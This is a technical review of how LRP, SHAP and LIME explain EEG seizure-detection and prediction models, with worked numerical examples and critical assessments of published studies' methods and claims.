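A long short-term memory network (LSTM) reads a signal step by step and carries a memory forward. Its gates, which take values between 0 and 1, control how much new information enters the memory and how much of the old remains. A bidirectional LSTM reads the recording forwards and backwards.

The LRP rules above divide a sum among its terms, so they don't cover gates, which multiply. If a gate of 0.5 lets through half of a signal of 4, the result is 2, and either factor could be credited with all of it, since the result would be zero without that factor. Gradient times input credits each factor with 2, for a total of 4, which is twice the result. The usual solution, which *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* attributes to Arras and colleagues, gives all of the relevance to the signal and none to the gate.

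*Analyzing Neuroimaging Data Through Recurrent Deep Learning Models* (2018) argues that the gate still has an effect, even though this rule seems to ignore it. A nearly closed gate makes the product small, so the product receives little relevance from the layer above. However, the rule doesn't show why the gate opened. If a sharp spike opens the gate and lets in the rhythm that follows, the rhythm receives the relevance and the spike receives none for opening the gate, though a neurologist might well consider that spike the most important event in the window.

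*Evaluation of the Relation between Ictal EEG Features and XAI Explanations* (Sánchez-Hernández, Torres-Ramos and colleagues, 2024) describes a study that applied LRP to a bidirectional LSTM that separated normal from epileptic signals in the Bonn dataset. It reports that the network reached 87.25% accuracy and that LRP gave each data point in the signal a relevance value. The study's researchers reported that many points were missing from these relevance values and that the implementation needed more work.

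The accuracy is low for Bonn, where other models have exceeded 99% on similar tasks, so the network may not have used some informative parts of the signal. If so, a faithful map should also leave them out. The gate rule may also have assigned too little relevance to points that mattered, as with the spike above.

A third possibility is that the network had forgotten them. If the forget gate stays at 0.9, only about half a percent of an early contribution is left after 50 steps, so a classifier that uses only the final state of each reading direction would depend mostly on the two ends of the recording. The Bonn data can't show which explanation is right, because the labels apply to whole snippets and don't mark which points are epileptic. Testing the network on signals with a known, artificially added discharge would be more informative.

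### Seizure prediction on CHB-MIT

Few other seizure studies use LRP. Among earlier studies of explained epilepsy models, Sánchez-Hernández and colleagues describe only the Bonn study as using it and four as using SHAP. A master's thesis by Gschwandtner (2020), *Deep learning for detecting interictal EEG biomarkers to assist differential epilepsy diagnosis*, included LRP among four methods for explaining networks that distinguish people with epilepsy from people without it using seizure-free recordings. All the explanations in its figures come from another of the four methods, attention pooling, in which the network learns a weight for each segment.

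The fullest application of LRP is a seizure prediction study by Jemal, Mezghani and colleagues (2022), *An Interpretable Deep Learning Classifier for Epileptic Seizure Prediction Using EEG Data*. They trained a separate convolutional network for each of 23 patients in the CHB-MIT dataset, labelling the 30 minutes before each seizure preictal and cutting the recordings into 5-second windows. The first layer of the network learns frequency filters and the next learns combinations of electrodes, so researchers can inspect both directly. For LRP, Jemal and colleagues followed a published recommendation to mix the rules, using the basic rule near the output, epsilon in the middle and gamma near the input.

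Jemal and colleagues averaged the relevance over time and mapped it onto the scalp for windows from seven patients whose seizures began in the frontal lobe. In correctly classified preictal windows with a high predicted probability, the frontal electrodes had the highest relevance. In misclassified windows, the relevance was spread over the whole scalp. They concluded that the channels near the seizure's origin mattered most to the prediction.

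The result is encouraging, but the maps could have other causes. Frontal electrodes also pick up blinks and eye movements, which is how Sturm and colleagues explained frontal relevance in their study. All seven patients had frontal seizures, so a network that relied on the frontal electrodes in everyone would have passed this test. Adding seven patients with seizures from the back of the head would have made the test much stronger. The contrast with the misclassified windows is also hard to interpret. If the researchers computed relevance for the predicted class, those maps show the evidence for "interictal", and there is no reason to expect that evidence to be frontal.

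The paper also describes negative scores as marking features irrelevant to the prediction. Under the rules it used, a negative score marks a feature that counted against the output, and irrelevant features score near zero. A clinician who followed the paper's description would dismiss the electrodes that counted against the alarm. Averaging scores over time adds to the problem, because an electrode with strong evidence both for and against the alarm can end up near zero.

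There are also reasons to be cautious about the predictor's reported performance. Jemal and colleagues report a sensitivity of 96.1% and 0.041 false alarms an hour for the patient-specific networks. But the specificity, the share of interictal windows classified correctly, was 84.6%. At 720 windows an hour, that is about 110 false positives an hour, so the alarm rate must depend on a further step that combines windows. The study used five-fold cross-validation on windows, balanced by class. Unless the researchers kept each seizure's windows in the same fold, the networks were tested on windows only seconds away from ones they had trained on. A single model for all patients did far worse, with a sensitivity of 67.17% and 0.6 false alarms an hour. If the patient-specific networks were partly recognising particular stretches of recording, their relevance maps would reflect that rather than a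 precursor of seizures.

### Transformers

Many of the newest EEG models are transformers, pretrained on large collections of recordings. A transformer divides its input into segments and combines information across them. It computes an attention weight for every pair and multiplies the segments' contents by these weights. Both the weights and the contents depend on the input, so the difficulty is the same as with an LSTM's gates, but it recurs in every layer.

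One way to apply layer-wise relevance propagation to attention is to treat the attention weights as fixed numbers and pass all the relevance to the contents. Suppose a segment draws on three others with weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, whose contents are 2, 1 and 0. The result is 1.6, of which the first contributes 1.4, the second 0.2 and the third nothing. This shows what information the network moved but not why it weighted the first segment so heavily, which may be more interesting when an alarm seems to depend on one brief event.

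Transformers also normalise their activations repeatedly, subtracting the average and dividing by the spread. An activation of 5.1 in a layer that averages 5.0 becomes 0.1 before the division. The basic rule splits a relevance of 1 at that point into 51 for the activation and −50 for the average. Across a dozen layers, such near-cancellations can fill the map with large scores of opposite sign. Special rules avoid this, for instance by treating parts of the normalisation as constants, but someone has to write them for each architecture and check that the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer.

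A lack of working software can still prevent researchers from using LRP on some models. In *EEG-PRISM*, Shama, Amornsirikul and Venkataraman (2026) set out to compare four explanation methods on five EEG models, as part of a method for mapping relevance to frequencies and brain sources. LRP ran on the two smaller networks, EEGNet and AttentionBaseNet. The researchers cite published LRP rules for transformers, but they found no stable Python implementation for the three large transformer-based models, LaBraM, CBraMod and LUNA. They used integrated gradients to analyse real seizures, partly because it worked on all five models.

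## SHAP

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) scores a feature by how much the model's output changes when that feature becomes known. Lundberg and Lee built it on the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). In its most general form, SHAP needs only the model's outputs, so it works on decision trees, which have no useful gradient, and on large transformers that lack stable software for layer-wise relevance propagation.

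### The average over all orders

The calculation starts by hiding every feature, replacing each with a stand-in value such as a baseline. It then reveals the features one at a time and credits each with the resulting change in output. That change depends on which features are already visible, so the calculation averages it over every possible order.

In the two-channel example, f = max(0, a + b − 1), with *a* = 2 on the left and *b* = 1 on the right. The baseline is zero on both sides.

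| Order | Left adds | Right adds |
|---|---|---|
| Left, then right | 1 | 1 |
| Right, then left | 2 | 0 |
| Average | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Adding the left first raises the score from 0 to 1, and adding the right then raises it to 2. If the right is added first, it only brings the total up to the threshold and the score stays at 0, so the left gets credit for the whole 2. Averaging the two orders gives Shapley values of 1.5 for the left and 0.5 for the right, which favours the left more strongly than the 4/3 and 2/3 from integrated gradients.

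With more features, it is quicker to group the orders by which features come first:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here d is the number of features, S is any set of features that leaves out feature i, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are visible. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of S come before i. With two features, this share is always one half. The second bracket is how much the output changes when feature i is added to S.

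Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties: local accuracy, missingness and consistency. Local accuracy means that the scores plus the model's output with all features hidden equal its actual output. Missingness means that any feature absent from the input gets a score of zero. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every combination of other features, its score cannot fall.

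The theorem does not by itself settle which explanation is right, because it applies only after someone has decided what v(S) means, that is, what the model receives in place of the hidden features. Integrated gradients also sum to the correct total but give a different answer, because they increase all the inputs together gradually, whereas SHAP switches each one fully on or off.

### The choice of baseline

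If a clinician compares the same window with an earlier one in which both sides were 1 above the patient's norm, the baseline becomes (1, 1), where the model's score is 1. Revealing the left side raises the score from 1 to 2, whichever side is revealed first. Revealing the right side changes nothing, because its value is 1 in both windows. The Shapley values are therefore 1 for the left and 0 for the right.

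Both answers are correct. The first explains why the score is 2 rather than 0, and the second explains why it is 2 rather than 1. But a clinician who sees a zero for the right side without knowing the baseline could easily conclude that the right temporal lobe was quiet, when it was 1 above the norm.

Most software averages over a background set of real examples instead of relying on a single baseline. With (0, 0) and (1, 1) as the background, the values become (1.25, 0.25). They add up to 1.5, the difference between the score of 2 and the average background score of 0.5. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* used 40 random training samples in each round of testing, and warns that the results may still depend on which samples are chosen.

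In seizure prediction, the make-up of the background matters as much as its size. If the training set is balanced between preictal and interictal windows, a random sample of it would be about half preictal, and the scores would compare the alarm with a mixture of the two. Using the patient's own interictal windows as the background avoids this. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) recommends that every analysis report its background data and how it replaced hidden features.

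### What counts as a feature

SHAP can score any part of a model's input that software can hide and reveal. Many seizure detectors work on computed features such as band power, which give the most readable explanations ("beta power at the left temporal electrode raised the score"). But the number of features grows quickly. Plabon, Mukit and colleagues (2026) computed 26 features for each of 19 scalp channels, or 494 in all, in *Conditional spatial classification of expert-confirmed interictal epileptiform discharge epochs*.

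A feature can also be a whole channel. *PySeizure* (2025) maps channel importance for detectors trained on the Temple University corpus and applied to CHB-MIT, and for detectors trained on CHB-MIT and applied to the Temple corpus. Aadi and colleagues scored regions of time and frequency in 30-second spectrograms for their detector. Other systems score each sample of the signal or, in a wearable device, each entire body signal, such as heart rate or movement.

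The choice affects the result, even when the model's calculation stays the same. Suppose two electrodes share the left side's excess in the two-channel example, each recording 1, and the right electrode also records 1. The score is still 2. The three inputs are equal and the model treats them identically, so each gets 2/3. The left side's total falls from 1.5 to 4/3 and the right's rises from 0.5 to 2/3, only because the left has more electrodes.

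Researchers often add up the scores of small features by channel, usually after taking absolute values. A channel with scores of +3 and −3 then gets a total of 6, the same as a channel with two scores of +3.

### Four approximations

Calculating SHAP values exactly requires the model's output for all 2ᵈ combinations of d features. For 19 electrodes, that is 524,288 combinations. With 40 background samples, a single window would take about 21 million runs of the model. For the 21,000 voltages in a 5-second window, the number of combinations has more than 6,000 digits.

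KernelSHAP runs the model on a random sample of combinations and fits a linear formula to the outputs, with one coefficient per feature. It weights each combination S by

w(S) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, |S|) · |S| · (d − |S|) ]

where C(d, |S|) is the number of combinations of that size. Lundberg and Lee showed that with these weights the coefficients are the Shapley values, provided that the fit covers all the combinations. With 19 electrodes, a combination of one electrode weighs about 24,000 times as much as a combination of nine. The nearly empty and nearly full combinations show most directly what a single electrode does.

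Because KernelSHAP samples combinations of features at random, two runs on the same alarm can rank the electrodes differently. Chen and colleagues compared several sampling methods on models with 10, 79 and 280 features. A version of KernelSHAP that pairs each combination with its complement was the most accurate on the two smaller models, but other methods beat it on the largest. Seizure detectors with hundreds of features are similar in size to the largest model, so it is worth checking that the scores have converged before showing them to anyone.

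TreeSHAP uses the structure of decision trees to compute Shapley values without random sampling. One version gives exact values for a chosen background set. The other replaces the background set with the share of training windows that followed each branch. Suppose a small tree first splits on whether left theta power is above 1. In 80% of training windows it isn't, and the tree outputs a risk of 0.1. In the other 20%, the tree splits on right theta power and outputs 0.9 if it is high and 0.3 if it is low. Half of these windows fall in each group.

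For a window that is high on both sides, the output is 0.9. With the left hidden, TreeSHAP follows both branches, and the output averages 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26. With the right hidden it is 0.6, and with both hidden it is 0.2. Averaging each side's contribution over the two orders in which the sides can be revealed gives 0.52 for the left and 0.18 for the right. These add up to 0.7, the difference between the output with both sides visible and the output with both hidden.

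DeepSHAP is a faster approximation for neural networks. It passes the difference between the actual window and a baseline back through the layers, much as layer-wise relevance propagation does with the output, and averages the results over a background set. In the two-channel example, the sum inside the model rises from −1 at the zero baseline to 2, a change of 3, while the output changes by 2. DeepSHAP's usual rule therefore passes back 2/3 of each input's change, which gives 4/3 to the left and 2/3 to the right. These add up to the correct total, but the exact SHAP values are 1.5 and 0.5. Chen and colleagues class DeepSHAP as biased for this reason, but still consider it useful because it is so fast.

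PartitionSHAP arranges the features in a hierarchy, for example electrodes within regions within hemispheres. It divides the output between the large groups, then divides each group's share among its members. If the two left electrodes from the earlier example form a group, the left side gets 1.5 again, or 0.75 per electrode, and the right gets 0.5. A side's total no longer depends on how many electrodes cover it. According to the SHAP software's documentation, the exact calculation takes time proportional to the square of the number of features if the hierarchy is balanced. The user has to supply or compute a sensible hierarchy, and different hierarchies can give different scores.

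### Correlated electrodes

Neighbouring scalp electrodes record much of the same activity, so the signal from one can't realistically disappear while the signal from the other stays the same. SHAP nevertheless creates thousands of recordings in which this happens. If it hides one electrode during a seizure by inserting a signal from a quiet window, the seizure appears to stop abruptly between two electrodes a few centimetres apart. The model's training data probably contained nothing like this, so its output may be close to arbitrary.

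SHAP can give misleading values when it hides one of two correlated electrodes. Suppose a model computes x₁ + 10 · max(0, x₁ − x₂) from two neighbouring electrodes that always give the same reading. On real recordings the second term is zero, so the output is x₁. When both electrodes read 1, the output is 1, but hiding the second electrode by setting it to zero raises the output to 11. With zero as the baseline for both electrodes, the Shapley values are 6 for the first and −5 for the second. A clinician would see strong evidence for a seizure beside strong evidence against it, although 5 of the 6 and all of the −5 come from the term that is always zero on real recordings.

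*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) measured how often this kind of error occurs in artificial data. Each example had 20 correlated features, and in 1% of examples the first five disagreed with the rest. A model learned to detect these outliers with 100% accuracy, so a correct explanation would give those five features the highest scores. The usual form of SHAP failed to do this in a quarter of cases when the data had little noise and in two thirds when they had more. The method mixes values from different examples, which itself creates outliers.

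The alternative, called the conditional version, replaces hidden features with values that fit the visible ones. For a hidden electrode, these are signals that plausibly accompany what its neighbours are recording. Frye and colleagues found far fewer errors this way. Lundberg and Lee originally defined SHAP like this, but such values are difficult to estimate. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that KernelSHAP assumes the features are independent and draws the replacements without regard to the visible ones.

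The conditional version can credit a feature the model never uses. Chen and colleagues describe a model that predicted mortality without body mass index, yet body mass index received a high score because it correlates with arm circumference and blood pressure. Similarly, an electrode that a seizure detector does not use could score as highly as a neighbouring electrode that it does use. The usual version is better when a loose electrode is suspected, because the question is which signals the model uses. The conditional version suits someone who wants to know where on the scalp the relevant information can be found, although neither version locates the start of a seizure.

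Some researchers reduce the problem of correlated features by scoring them in groups. *Prediction of chronological age from resting-state EEG power* clusters correlated features before interpreting their SHAP values. *SHAP value-based ERP analysis (SHERPA)*, a study of the brain's responses to stimuli, states that SHAP cannot in theory handle correlated features but reports plausible clusters of electrodes and time points. This is only mildly reassuring. In a seizure study using the CHB-MIT dataset, Sánchez-Hernández and colleagues found no moderate or high correlation between SHAP scores and EEG features.

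### One predictor for all patients

Dissanayake, Fernando and colleagues (2020) made an early application of SHAP to seizure prediction in *Patient-independent Epileptic Seizure Prediction using Deep Learning Models*. They believed this was the first study to examine how individual channels contribute to a seizure predictor. They aimed to build a single network for all 24 cases in CHB-MIT instead of one per patient.

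They labelled the hour before each seizure preictal, used interictal data at least four hours from any seizure, and cut both into about 159,000 10-second windows. The input was mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, a compact description of a signal's spectrum that is common in speech recognition. Their better network simultaneously learned to distinguish preictal from interictal windows and to tell whether two windows came from the same patient.

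The network classified 91.54% of windows correctly in ten-fold cross-validation, where the training data included other windows from the same patients. When the researchers tested it on each patient after training on all the others, average accuracy fell to 58.55%, ranging from 37% to 79%. "Patient-independent" therefore meant that one model covered many known patients, and that model mostly failed on new ones.

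SHAP gave a score to every coefficient, and Dissanayake and colleagues added up the absolute values for each channel over several hours of recording. In patient 6, the leading channel changed when the prediction switched from interictal to preictal, 75 minutes before the seizure. Patient 9 showed a similar change at the switch. Patient 7 did not, although the prediction switched just as clearly. In a seizure-free recording from patient 4, one channel dominated throughout.

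A change of leading channel could mean that preictal activity had emerged in a particular region. It could equally reflect a change in sleep, a shifted electrode, or different channels supporting the model's two possible predictions. Absolute SHAP values make these explanations harder to distinguish because they don't show whether the new leading channel was raising the preictal score. In patient 9, the switch came about three hours before the seizure. The training labels left out the period between one and four hours before a seizure, so they can't confirm that a preictal state had begun by then.

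Almost every channel appeared to contribute in these recordings. That may be true, but each channel's total combined 2,613 absolute scores, so small errors added up, whereas signed errors would have partly cancelled. The network had also learned, as a second task, to tell patients apart, so some of what SHAP highlighted may have been characteristic of the patient and unrelated to the coming seizure.

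### Newborns, with the heart signal added

In *Interpretable Multimodal EEG-ECG Framework for Neonatal Seizure Prediction and Patient-Adaptive Transfer Learning*, Ranasingha, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2025) tried to predict seizures in newborn babies from EEG and an electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity. Only nine of the 79 babies in a dataset from Helsinki had both seizures that all three experts agreed on and enough data before and between those seizures. The network took 5-second windows of 18 EEG channels and one ECG channel, and the researchers labelled the 30 minutes before a seizure as preictal.

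On babies it had not trained on, the network reached 58.5% accuracy, almost the same as in the CHB-MIT study. Further training on one minute each of preictal and interictal data from the new baby raised this to 81.6%, and five minutes of each raised it to 95.9%. The last figure calls for caution because three of the nine babies had only one seizure, so their training and test data came from the same preictal period. The method also requires a labelled seizure from each baby before it can start predicting.

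Ranasingha and colleagues produced scalp maps by averaging the SHAP scores from three preictal windows per baby. In most babies, the highest-scoring channels partly agreed with the clinically reported seizure location. The researchers took this as a sign that the model had found physiologically meaningful patterns and not only quirks of the dataset, but noted that experts had not yet validated the maps. The network had been trained on other windows from the same babies, so the agreement is weak evidence about how SHAP would explain an alarm in a new baby.

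Their measure of channel importance also favours consistent scores over large ones, because they divided each channel's mean SHAP score by the standard deviation of its scores. A channel with a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.001 gets an importance of 10, while a channel with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2 gets 0.5. The maps also set negative values to zero and rescale the colours for each baby, so every baby's map has a darkest channel.

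The maps leave out the ECG, even though adding it slightly improved the network in cross-validation. A clinician at the cot side would surely want to know whether an alarm came from the ECG.

Plabon and colleagues included ECG in a different task. Their models classified windows containing interictal discharges (brief abnormal bursts between seizures) by scalp region. The best accuracy was 88.9% with EEG alone and 93.3% with two ECG channels added. In the model with ECG, SHAP attributed 30.9% of total importance to the ECG, which supplied less than a tenth of the inputs.

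The ECG, a heart signal, is surprisingly helpful in deciding whether a discharge is frontal or occipital. Plabon and colleagues caution that it may carry patient identity or recording conditions. They split the data by window, so the same patient could appear in both training and testing. If a patient's discharges usually come from one region, a model that recognises the patient's heartbeat can guess the region without using the EEG. SHAP showed that the model relies on the ECG, but only a test on new patients could show whether this is a shortcut.

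### Wearable sensors and a false alarm

Body signals are easier to interpret than EEG channels, since most people know what makes a heart rate rise. In *Opening the Black Box*, Hasija, Kuschel and colleagues (2025) used wrist and ankle sensors on children at Boston Children's Hospital. They selected 38 of the 450 enrolled patients, who had 59 tonic-clonic seizures in total (these involve stiffening and jerking of the whole body). They trained separate models to detect and predict seizures.

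The detector used heart rate and movement and reached an average accuracy of 75% and an area under the ROC curve of 0.81. For one child's seizure, SHAP attributed 90% of the contribution to large jerking movements and 10% to a rise in heart rate. For another child's, the detector relied mainly on heart rate. The detector also raised a false alarm for the second child, which SHAP attributed to changes in movement and heart rate.

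The detector's only input was movement, so the SHAP scores could hardly have pointed to anything else. They are useful because they show which seconds of movement raised the detector's output, and a nurse or parent can compare those seconds with what the child was doing. Climbing stairs would be an ordinary explanation for the alarm, but if the child was asleep, the scores don't settle whether the alarm was false.

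The prediction model classified the five minutes before a seizure using heart rate, skin conductance, skin temperature and time of day. It had an accuracy of 81.7% and an area under the curve of 0.80. Hasija and colleagues show the SHAP contributions for two rounds of cross-validation. Time of day contributed most in one, and a recurrent network that processed the sensor signals stood out in the other. For one correctly predicted seizure, SHAP highlighted a high level of skin conductance before the seizure.

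Time of day can be a legitimate predictor, as many patients' seizures follow a daily rhythm. But a model that relies mostly on time of day would give much the same warning every evening, whatever the sensors recorded. SHAP can show that the model uses time of day, but not whether the sensor data add anything beyond it. Meisel (2020) tested this in 69 patients with wristbands by comparing the forecasts with those for surrogate seizures matched for time of day. Forecasts beat chance in 43% of patients, and time of day alone did not account for the result. The same comparison would be a good next step for the Boston model.

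*Explainable AI Using Inherently Interpretable Components for Wearable-based Health Monitoring* (2026) illustrates a more practical problem with explaining these devices' predictions. For one correctly detected seizure, a variant of SHAP gave equal importance to the maximum, mean, minimum and standard deviation of the heart rate. These features overlap so much that a clinician can learn little from the scores except that heart rate mattered. The paper's own method, built on components chosen to be meaningful, gave most of the weight to the average heart rate relative to the patient's baseline, which a clinician can check at once.

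### Fewer channels and features

Developers also use SHAP to shrink their models. They average each feature's absolute scores over many windows, rank the features and retrain with only the highest-ranked ones. *Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence to Obtain Efficient Seizure-Detection Models* (Vieira, Guedes and colleagues, 2023) started with 13 features from each of 19 EEG channels, 247 in total. A model made of many decision trees classified 97.43% of test windows correctly.

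They then identified the channels and feature types that appeared most often near the top of the SHAP ranking. A model using four feature types from each of five channels, 20 features in total, reached 96.41% accuracy, and one with only six features reached 95.64%. Cutting the features from 247 to 20 added about eight errors on a test set of 779 windows. A five-electrode detector would be cheaper, quicker to apply and more comfortable to wear.

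The result doesn't show that the other 14 channels carried no information. They may largely duplicate the five that remained, in which case 20 features picked at random might have done nearly as well. A comparison with random selections would show how much the SHAP ranking contributed. *SHAP-AAD* (2025) applied the same idea to recognising which speaker a listener is attending to. It ranked channels with DeepSHAP in one network, then trained a different kind of network on the highest-ranked ones.

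A SHAP ranking of channels averaged over many patients is of little use to a clinician interpreting a particular alarm, because a channel that is rarely useful overall may be the only one that matters for that patient. None of Vieira and colleagues' five electrodes sits over the right temporal lobe. A detector using only those five could miss a small seizure confined to that area almost entirely, and its average accuracy across patients would barely change.

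## LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) explains one output at a time. It fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour around a single window, and the formula's coefficients are the explanation. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME with examples from text and photographs. LIME needs only the model's outputs, so it can be applied to any seizure detector. The same is true of KernelSHAP, which appeared a year later and works in much the same way.

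### Fitting a formula around one window

Suppose a detector gives a 10-second window a seizure probability of 0.9. LIME divides the window into parts, such as ten one-second segments, and gives each part an on/off switch. The parts can also be channels, areas of a spectrogram or computed features. LIME then makes perhaps a thousand copies of the window, switches off a random selection of segments in each, and runs the detector on every copy. It fits a linear formula that estimates the detector's output from the switches, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. Each segment's coefficient is its attribution score. A coefficient of 0.3 means that, for inputs similar to this window, keeping the segment raises the probability by about 0.3.

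Ribeiro and colleagues write the objective as:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

Here f is the model, x is the window and g is a candidate formula from a set G of simple ones. L measures how badly g reproduces the model's outputs near x, and Ω penalises complexity. For a linear formula, L is a weighted sum of squared errors:

L = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))², with πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

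The sum runs over the altered copies. Each copy z has a list of switches z′ (1 for on, 0 for off) and a distance D from the original. The kernel width σ sets how quickly a copy's weight falls with distance. Ribeiro and colleagues used Ω to limit the number of non-zero coefficients, so a clinician might see the ten most important segments instead of all 190.

When LIME represents an input as parts that are either present or absent, it can't express everything a model responds to. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", which no list of present and absent patches can explain. LIME would have the same problem with a seizure detector that responds to a rhythm slowing gradually across the whole window.

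### The two channels, switched on and off

In the two-channel example, f = max(0, *a* + *b* − 1), with *a* = 2 on the left and *b* = 1 on the right. Switching a side off sets its value to zero. Two sides give only four combinations, so the software can run them all.

| Sides kept | Model's score | Fitted score, equal weights | Weight by closeness | Fitted score, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2 | 1.75 | 1 | 17/9 |
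| Left only | 1 | 1.25 | 0.5 | 11/9 |
| Right only | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2/9 |
| Neither | 0 | −0.25 | 0.25 | −4/9 |

With equal weights, the coefficients are 1.5 for the left and 0.5 for the right. These match the Shapley values, though the two methods generally differ when there are more features. If switching off each side halves a copy's weight, the coefficients become 5/3 and 2/3. This corresponds to a kernel width of about 1.2 when D² is the number of sides switched off.

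As the kernel narrows further, the coefficients approach 2 and 1, the drops in score when the software removes only the left side or only the right. The left-to-right ratio therefore falls from 3:1 to 2:1, although the model, window and baseline stay the same. A clinician would have to know the kernel width to interpret the ratio, and few published maps include it.

The fit is also inexact. The weighted formula gives the real window a score of about 1.89 instead of 2. No straight-line formula can match all four scores, because the model has a threshold and the formula doesn't. The error is small here, and the formula accounts for 94% of the weighted variation in the scores. Ribeiro and colleagues sensibly suggest showing users an estimate of the fit, but a good fit doesn't determine which kernel width to use, since a formula fitted with equal weights reaches 91%.

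### Choosing the segments

Photographs contain objects with visible edges, and LIME's image software groups similar neighbouring pixels into patches. EEG has no such obvious units. *TS-MULE* (2021), which adapts LIME to time series, describes such data as generally hard to segment without domain knowledge.

Equal segments are the simplest choice, but *Interpretation of Time-Series Deep Models* (2023) warns that they can combine conflicting activity in one segment or split uniform activity across several. For example, a one-second segment containing the end of a seizure and the start of recovery gets a single score for both.

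Shorter segments locate activity more precisely but increase the number of coefficients LIME has to estimate. Nineteen channels over 10 seconds make 190 one-second segments or 760 quarter-second ones. Removing a shorter segment also affects the model's output less. If a rhythmic discharge fills the whole window, removing a quarter of a second from one channel may barely change the output, so every segment may score close to zero even though the discharge caused the alarm.

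Another option is to base the segment boundaries on the signal itself. *On the Soundness of XAI in Prognostics and Health Management (PHM)* (2023), a study of equipment monitoring, compared equal segments with segments chosen to minimise squared error. Measuring that error from each segment's average would work poorly for EEG, because the voltage averages roughly zero both before and during a seizure. Frequency or amplitude would be a better guide to where the seizure begins.

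Audio researchers have divided sound by time, by frequency and by both, according to the survey *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025). Dividing by both seems to suit EEG, since clinicians describe seizures in terms of rhythms. *Time is Not Enough* (2024) added noise to time series and counted how many explanations stayed the same. For every method it tested, explanations based on time and frequency were more stable than those based on time alone. Sánchez-Hernández and colleagues took a related approach to ictal EEG, using the image version of LIME, which gives every value in a patch the same score.

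Applying LIME to computed features avoids the segmentation problem, but the explanation is only as readable as the features. *A deep hybrid CNN-BiLSTM-BiGRU architecture with explainability for mild cognitive impairment detection* shows LIME's explanation of an EEG segment that the model classed as healthy with a probability of 0.97. The leading evidence was that frequency bin 23 at electrode Fp2 had a value of −2.81 or less, which would be of very little use to a neurologist.

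The way LIME's results are displayed also matters. *High-gamma and beta bursts in the left supramarginal gyrus*, a study of verbal memory, kept the 20% of segments with the largest coefficients. This rule always highlights a fifth of the recording, even when no segment has much effect on the model's output.

### Cutting a continuous signal

LIME can't leave a gap in an EEG, so it has to replace each removed segment with another signal. *Interpretation of Time-Series Deep Models* lists random segments from the original dataset, the segment's mean, and artificially generated signals as possible replacements. *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (2025) examines zeros, random noise and a range of constant values, focusing on whether the same replacement affects some classes more than others. This very likely happens in EEG. A flat line removes the evidence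 from a seizure window but changes little in a quiet one, so LIME may have almost no information for explaining why a detector did not raise an alarm.

Replacing a segment with a flat line can also create evidence if the line has sharp edges. The simple detector that scores a trace by its total upward movement gives 100 to a slow wave that rises from 0 to 100 microvolts in one second and falls back to 0 in the next. If LIME divides this wave into four half-second segments and replaces the third, which falls from 100 to 50, with zeros, the trace drops to 0 and then jumps by 50 microvolts where the fourth segment begins. The score rises to 150.

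The third segment contributed nothing to the original score, since it only falls, but LIME with a narrow kernel gives it a score of −50, which a clinician would read as evidence against a seizure. With equal weights its score is +25, because many copies also lack the second segment, and the trace then jumps from 0 to 100 where the third begins. If each removal halves the weight, the two effects cancel and the score is 0. The segment's score comes entirely from removing parts of the trace, and its sign depends on the kernel width.

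Real detectors are less crude, but many respond to sharp transients because epileptic spikes are sharp transients. Joining the cut ends with a straight line would avoid the jumps, though a straight line isn't normal EEG either. A segment of the patient's own interictal EEG, blended in at the edges, would probably be closer to the model's training data.

*Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) measured this problem by comparing the distribution of altered time series with that of the originals. Conventional masking moved the series significantly further from the real data than the paper's own method. As with SHAP, the model's output for such unrealistic copies may mean little.

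### Different runs, different explanations

Like KernelSHAP, LIME chooses its copies at random, so two runs on the same alarm can give different explanations. In the two-channel example, if a small sample misses the copy with only the right side, the remaining three copies give scores of 1 and 1. If it misses the copy with only the left side instead, the scores are 2 and 0. A few dozen random copies will almost certainly include all four combinations, but 20 segments have more than a million combinations and 190 segments have far too many to cover.

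Ribeiro and colleagues called the method fairly robust to sampling noise, because distant copies get little weight. Later work has mostly contradicted them. *S-LIME* (2021) ran LIME 100 times on one case from a breast cancer dataset, and the top five features varied between runs. It attributes the variation to the random copies and to LIME's use of lasso to choose a few features, which makes spurious choices more likely. *Green LIME* (2025) calls instability the most frequent criticism of the method.

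The kernel width strongly affects stability. With σ = 0.5 and D² equal to the number of removed segments, removing one segment cuts a copy's weight to 0.018 and removing two cuts it to 0.0003. The fit then depends on the few copies that are missing only one segment. *GLIME* (2023) found that when the kernel was narrow, LIME was more stable without the weights.

A wider kernel makes explanations more stable but less local. A common default width is 0.75 times the square root of the number of features. If D² is again the number of removed segments, a copy with half its segments missing still gets 41% of the original's weight, so the explanation of a single seizure depends heavily on recordings that are half blank.

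Using more altered copies of the input makes LIME's explanations more stable but takes more computing time. *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023) tested text classifiers and found that, with fewer than about 4,000 copies on one set of film reviews, slight changes in the number of copies gave very different explanations. Some earlier analyses had used 500. Long recordings probably need even more copies. In *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (2026), which worked with sequences of events, LIME's stability fell as the sequences grew longer. The correlation between length and stability was −0.66 for a neural network, but only −0.16 for a model made of decision trees.

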